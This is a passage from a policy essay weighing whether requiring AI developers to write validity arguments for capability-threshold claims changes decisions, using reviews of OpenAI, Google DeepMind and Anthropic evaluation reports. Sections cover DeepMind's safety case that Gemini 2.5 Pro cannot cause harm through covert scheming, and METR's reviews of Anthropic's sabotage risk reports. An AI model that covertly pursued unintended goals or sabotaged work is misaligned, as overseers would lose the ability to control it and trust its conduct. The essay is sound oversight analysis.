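Supporters of validity arguments have one main reply to all these objections. They say that when a developer has to write down why a score supports its conclusion, threshold claims with too little evidence behind them come to light. The reply needs four premises:

1. Some threshold claims lack adequate support.
2. Writing out the reasoning makes the gap visible.
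3. Somebody notices the gap.
4. The decision improves as a result.

Evidence for the first three premises doesn't establish the fourth, because a developer can read a damning review and carry on. An unsupported claim can also be true. If a developer tossed a coin to decide whether its model was below a threshold, and the coin came up "below", a reviewer who found out would have exposed a serious gap, but the model might still be harmless.

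### Developers' test reports in spring 2025

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman examined reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic explained why their models weren't too dangerous. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do on safety.

OpenAI had written that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. That ability would have put them over the company's "High" risk threshold, so the wording implied that they were still below it. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3, its leading model at the time. The model did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, the point at which strong models all score too high to be distinguished.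 It matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three.

To conclude from these scores that o3 was still below the threshold, OpenAI had to assume something more, such as that a model can beat experts at biology tests without helping a novice much in a laboratory. That is plausible, since novices may fail because of poor technique, and that summer's novice trial found no clear benefit from AI. But according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached its conclusion or what results would have changed it. These tests therefore gave little reason to think o3 was safe, though the high scores didn't prove it was dangerous.

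He found similar omissions elsewhere:

| Claim | Evidence in the report | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks dangerous abilities relating to biological and similar weapons | Scores on six multiple-choice tests, and a mention of open-ended testing | Whether the model is weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it is stronger |
| Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't need ASL-3 safeguards | Scores on various tests, many with cut-offs | What most of the cut-offs mean, and which tests decided the matter |
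| OpenAI's models lack dangerous cyber abilities | Results that include 70% on professional-level hacking exercises for its Deep Research system | What score would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind's models lack dangerous cyber abilities | Scores low enough to suggest that this is true | What score would indicate danger |

Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies' elicitation was often poor. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman wanted it to explain why.

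The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, but later gave its models only one try at AI research tasks. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing such a task under the old plan and a 10% chance under the new practice. By contrast, Google DeepMind recalculated the score on its one AI research test to allow several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

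Meta's conclusion that a model lacked dangerous cyber abilities is the clearest example of a true claim with bad support. Meta relied on its own tests, but when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, performance on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agrees that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities but calls Meta's reasoning "totally wrong".

He calls his elicitation examples cherry-picked, because outsiders can't see enough to study elicitation systematically. His judgments about missing explanations are easier to check, and others have reached similar ones. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed the same companies' tests for biological risk and found that benchmarks with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, the companies gave too little information for readers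 to work out what the results meant. The STREAM review of three reports from the same spring supports the same conclusion. The first premise is therefore well supported, at least for that period.

### A change of position within three months

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. The review probably did not cause Anthropic's change of position, because Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May, before the review came out. The other companies changed their position after the review, but better test results, the reason Anthropic gave for its decision, could explain that just as well, so the timing is not evidence that the review contributed.

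Stein-Perlman thought good dangerous-capability tests were better than nothing, but he didn't expect companies' results to have much effect on their safeguards or on decisions about training and release, and he doubted that the tests would help governments. Anthropic's decision is some evidence that he was too pessimistic about the tests, but it doesn't show that explaining them better would have made a difference.

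The change also moved the dispute to safeguards. A company that says its model may be dangerous no longer has to defend the claim that the model is below the threshold, but it has to show that its safeguards work. In August, Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence that they could block misuse of their models, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards.

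### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Stein-Perlman could see that an explanation was missing from these reports without having a validity argument to read, so a critic doesn't need one to notice a gap. But a written argument should let a critic identify which step fails, and Google DeepMind has published a document that can be used to test this.

The document is a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it. Its main argument has a simple form. Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm in this way, S that it can act covertly as well as the most skilled people, and W that it has basic awareness of its own situation:

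H → (S ∧ W)

¬S ∨ ¬W

Therefore ¬H

If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, the conclusion follows. A critic who rejects it has to find fault with one of the two premises or show that the terms are too vague for the premises to mean much.

Barrett and colleagues found several vague terms:

- **"Severe harm"** has no definition in the safety case. The reviewers had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
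- **"AI model"** could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails.
- **"Internal deployment"** could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.

The last ambiguity affects how much evidence the case needs, since a mistake in a small research team does less damage than one in Search. The safety case also doesn't describe what future behavior would make it invalid. Barrett and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, because the company is trying to improve many of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on.

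Google DeepMind's first premise is that severe harm requires both abilities. The company supports this partly by claiming that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and it labels the evidence for that claim "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

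The reviewers offer two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike case clearly meets their definition. Google DeepMind could also answer that it meant deliberate harm, and that accidents show little about what a malicious employee could do. But it would then have to rewrite the premise, which currently covers accidents too.

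A weak first premise limits what any amount of testing can achieve. In an invented example, there is a 70% chance that severe harm requires both of two abilities, and the tests for each ability have a 70% chance of correctly showing that the model lacks it. If the two test results are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and the argument is sound with probability 0.7 × 0.91 ≈ 64%. Better tests could raise the 91%, but the total could never exceed 70%.

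The tests also had the same extrapolation gap as the virus example. Barrett and colleagues thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show either ability on the tasks the company had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack those abilities in real use.

They reached these ratings with a technique from confirmation theory, which asks whether the evidence E would be more likely if the claim C were true than if it were false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

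P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose a biologist in the virus example thinks that a score of 41 or lower has a 60% chance if the model is below the threshold and a 30% chance if it is above, a ratio of 2. If she was already 90% confident that the model was below, such a score should raise her confidence to about 95%. A colleague who also starts at 90% but puts the second figure at 50% gets a ratio of 1.2 and should move only to about 92%. Neither has data to settle the difference. Barrett and colleagues had the same difficulty and gave no numerical estimates in their main text. The two members who applied the technique found it valuable for examining the evidence from different angles but called its outputs "not directly useful".

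Some of their other complaints are less persuasive. They list many departures from the conventions of one notation for safety arguments, and Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the review method the team used. They also judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether it had informed the deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only exploratory research, which would have needed much less rigor.

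The undefined terms and the weak support for the claim about human oversight would still be faults in a research paper. Critics could find them because Google DeepMind wrote down its premises, and Barrett and colleagues praise its reasoning as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying AI models. This is good evidence for the second premise, though it comes from a single document.

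### What it took to notice the gaps

The review took four person-months, with six people each working about one day a week for three months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing. Some had never worked on safety cases, which suggests that a regulator could train people to review them.

The team had little contact with Google DeepMind, so it spent part of those four months working out things the company hadn't supplied, such as a list of ways the model could cause harm, rather than finding flaws. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case quickly on grounds they discovered very early, then asked for the missing information. A regulator might therefore need much less than four person-months to send back an argument with undefined terms. It would need more for an argument that went through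 several rounds, since the four person-months covered only one.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what reviewers can find when the developer cooperates. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk from misaligned autonomous actions. METR (2025) read an unredacted draft, asked for more evidence and agreed that the risk was low. METR thought one claim was imprecise about which tasks it covered, so some of the conclusions might be overconfident. The exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review.

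Similarly, METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was also less sure than Anthropic that the company's tests would have revealed misaligned behavior.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

A later METR review directly concerns a threshold claim in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. This argument depended on the claim that the model could not fully automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

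According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer. A larger survey with the same options would have had the same flaw. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage.

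Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and wrote that they had either been considering an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) pointed out in its original version of the review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have reported 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

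METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard in this case, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But it thought that following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the results. The opening line also described the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the stricter ASL-4 standard applied.

Some of the gaps METR found were visible in the report's reasoning. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences, but gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated first. It also assumed that ruling out full automation was enough. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, and that this might create the same risks.

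Readers of the Risk Report could not have found out that one employee never answered the survey, though. The system card, a separate document about the model, disclosed the five initial responses, but Anthropic told METR about that employee in private correspondence and also gave it the survey questions privately. A written argument can therefore show a reviewer which step to check, but the reviewer still needs the underlying evidence to check it. This supports the third premise for reviewers with access to that evidence, but gives critics a reason to doubt it for everyone else.

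METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had privately supplied further evidence that meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk. METR also relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous area of research. This is a reasonable basis for a judgment made in May, but the months of use came after the release and so could not have justified the release. The review of the sabotage report relied on the same kind of evidence, and the Nimrod's long flying record shows that a period without incidents can be misleadingly reassuring.

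Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been obvious. METR wants to limit the developer's control to redactions in future. Until that changes, favorable reviews may be more likely to appear than unfavorable ones.

### Whether any decision changed

None of these reviews reports that a developer delayed a release, added a safeguard or withdrew a threshold claim because of a gap the reviewers found. They report only changes to documents. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. Those corrections make the report more accurate but don't change its conclusion.

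The reviews had little chance to change decisions. METR began its official review of the section on automated research on March 6, after the release of Opus 4.6, and published the review on May 8. Barrett and colleagues finished their paper in April 2026, about ten months after Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions, so a company that followed all its advice might still have released the same models. The reviews therefore provide only weak evidence that scrutiny can't change decisions, and no evidence that it does.

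The fourth premise matters a great deal to whether the requirement is worth its cost. The earlier inequality used p for the probability that a validity argument stops a mistaken below-threshold claim. This can be broken down as

p = f × g × n × d

where f is the chance that the claim is false, g the chance that a written argument then reveals the gap, n the chance that somebody notices it, and d the chance that the decision changes. Each of the last three applies only if the earlier steps have gone well.

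In an invented example, f is 10%, g is 80%, n is 70% and d is 10%, so p is 0.56%. That is just below the 0.6% needed to make the requirement worthwhile when a missing justification led to stronger safeguards. Perfectly clear writing would raise g to 100% and p to 0.7%. Raising d to 50% instead would raise p to 2.8%. Even if d were 100%, meaning the decision always changed, p would be only 5.6%, still below the 7.6% needed when a missing justification led to a 30-day halt.

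Anthropic revised one of its own conclusions in August 2026, but the case is awkward for supporters of explicit reasoning because the company's February Risk Report had missed the problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company found that its filters for biological weapons content had not covered the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. A later search of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. The Risk Report had not considered these platforms at all, and Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low.

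That claim was about safeguards, not a capability threshold, but the same thing could happen to a validity argument. Reviewers who read an argument closely can check whether its stated premises support the conclusion, but they may not notice a risk that the author never thought of. METR had not reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so the case doesn't show that outside reviewers would have missed the platforms. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers make their own list of the ways a system could cause harm and then compare it with the developer's. This would give them a better chance of finding an omission.

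The August report also contained a review by Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it didn't fully address them before the deadline and published the report anyway.

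A developer can also respond to an unsupported claim by changing the threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give those attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, and the report doesn't hide the change. But if a rule only requires a model to be below the current threshold, nobody has to justify changing that threshold.

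### What a mandate would add

Critics can point out that researchers found all these gaps in documents that companies had published without being legally required to write validity arguments. If voluntary publication already exposes weak claims, a mandate may only add cost.

However, the companies in these examples are among those that publish the most. In 2025 Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but didn't share the results. Amazon did limited testing of its Nova models and didn't share those results either. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta's and Amazon's reasoning was better or worse than OpenAI's.

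Voluntary review also lets the developer decide which claims outsiders may examine. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version to assess risks such as autonomy, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. Its current policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" public external review, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body connected with the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so as of August.

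A mandate could cover companies that publish nothing and give reviewers a right to the underlying evidence, with no veto for the developer. It could also require the review to come before the decision. METR's work on the automated research section took about nine weeks from its official start to publication, which is a long time to hold up a release. The safeguards-first rule would avoid that wait, at least for risks the stronger safeguards address.

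Some evidence suggests that companies write such arguments when they expect they may be required to. Bowman and colleagues describe the pilot report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's own policy. Such a policy isn't a legal mandate, and a company willing to practice may be unusually conscientious.

The same problem affects most of the evidence for the second premise. Google DeepMind chose to publish an explicit safety case, so critics could see its premises. A company that had to submit one might ask its lawyers to make every premise vague enough to defend. Applying evidence from voluntary documents to compulsory ones is an extrapolation that nobody has tested for AI. Requiring companies to define key terms would make vague premises easier to reject, but it wouldn't make the companies candid.

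When publication is voluntary, companies that disclose more expose themselves to more criticism. Google DeepMind drew many criticisms because it had disclosed more of its reasoning than most companies, and Barrett and colleagues worry that publishing such reviews could discourage others from sharing safety cases. If every developer near a threshold had to submit an argument, none could avoid such criticism by keeping quiet.

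The mandate could start by requiring companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, rather than requiring a full validity argument. Stein-Perlman asked companies for both explanations and thought providing them "should be easy". They would have filled most of the gaps he found in his review, and they take far less work than a laboratory study. After a day's reading, a regulator could send back any claim that lacked them and reserve the months of expert review for the rest.
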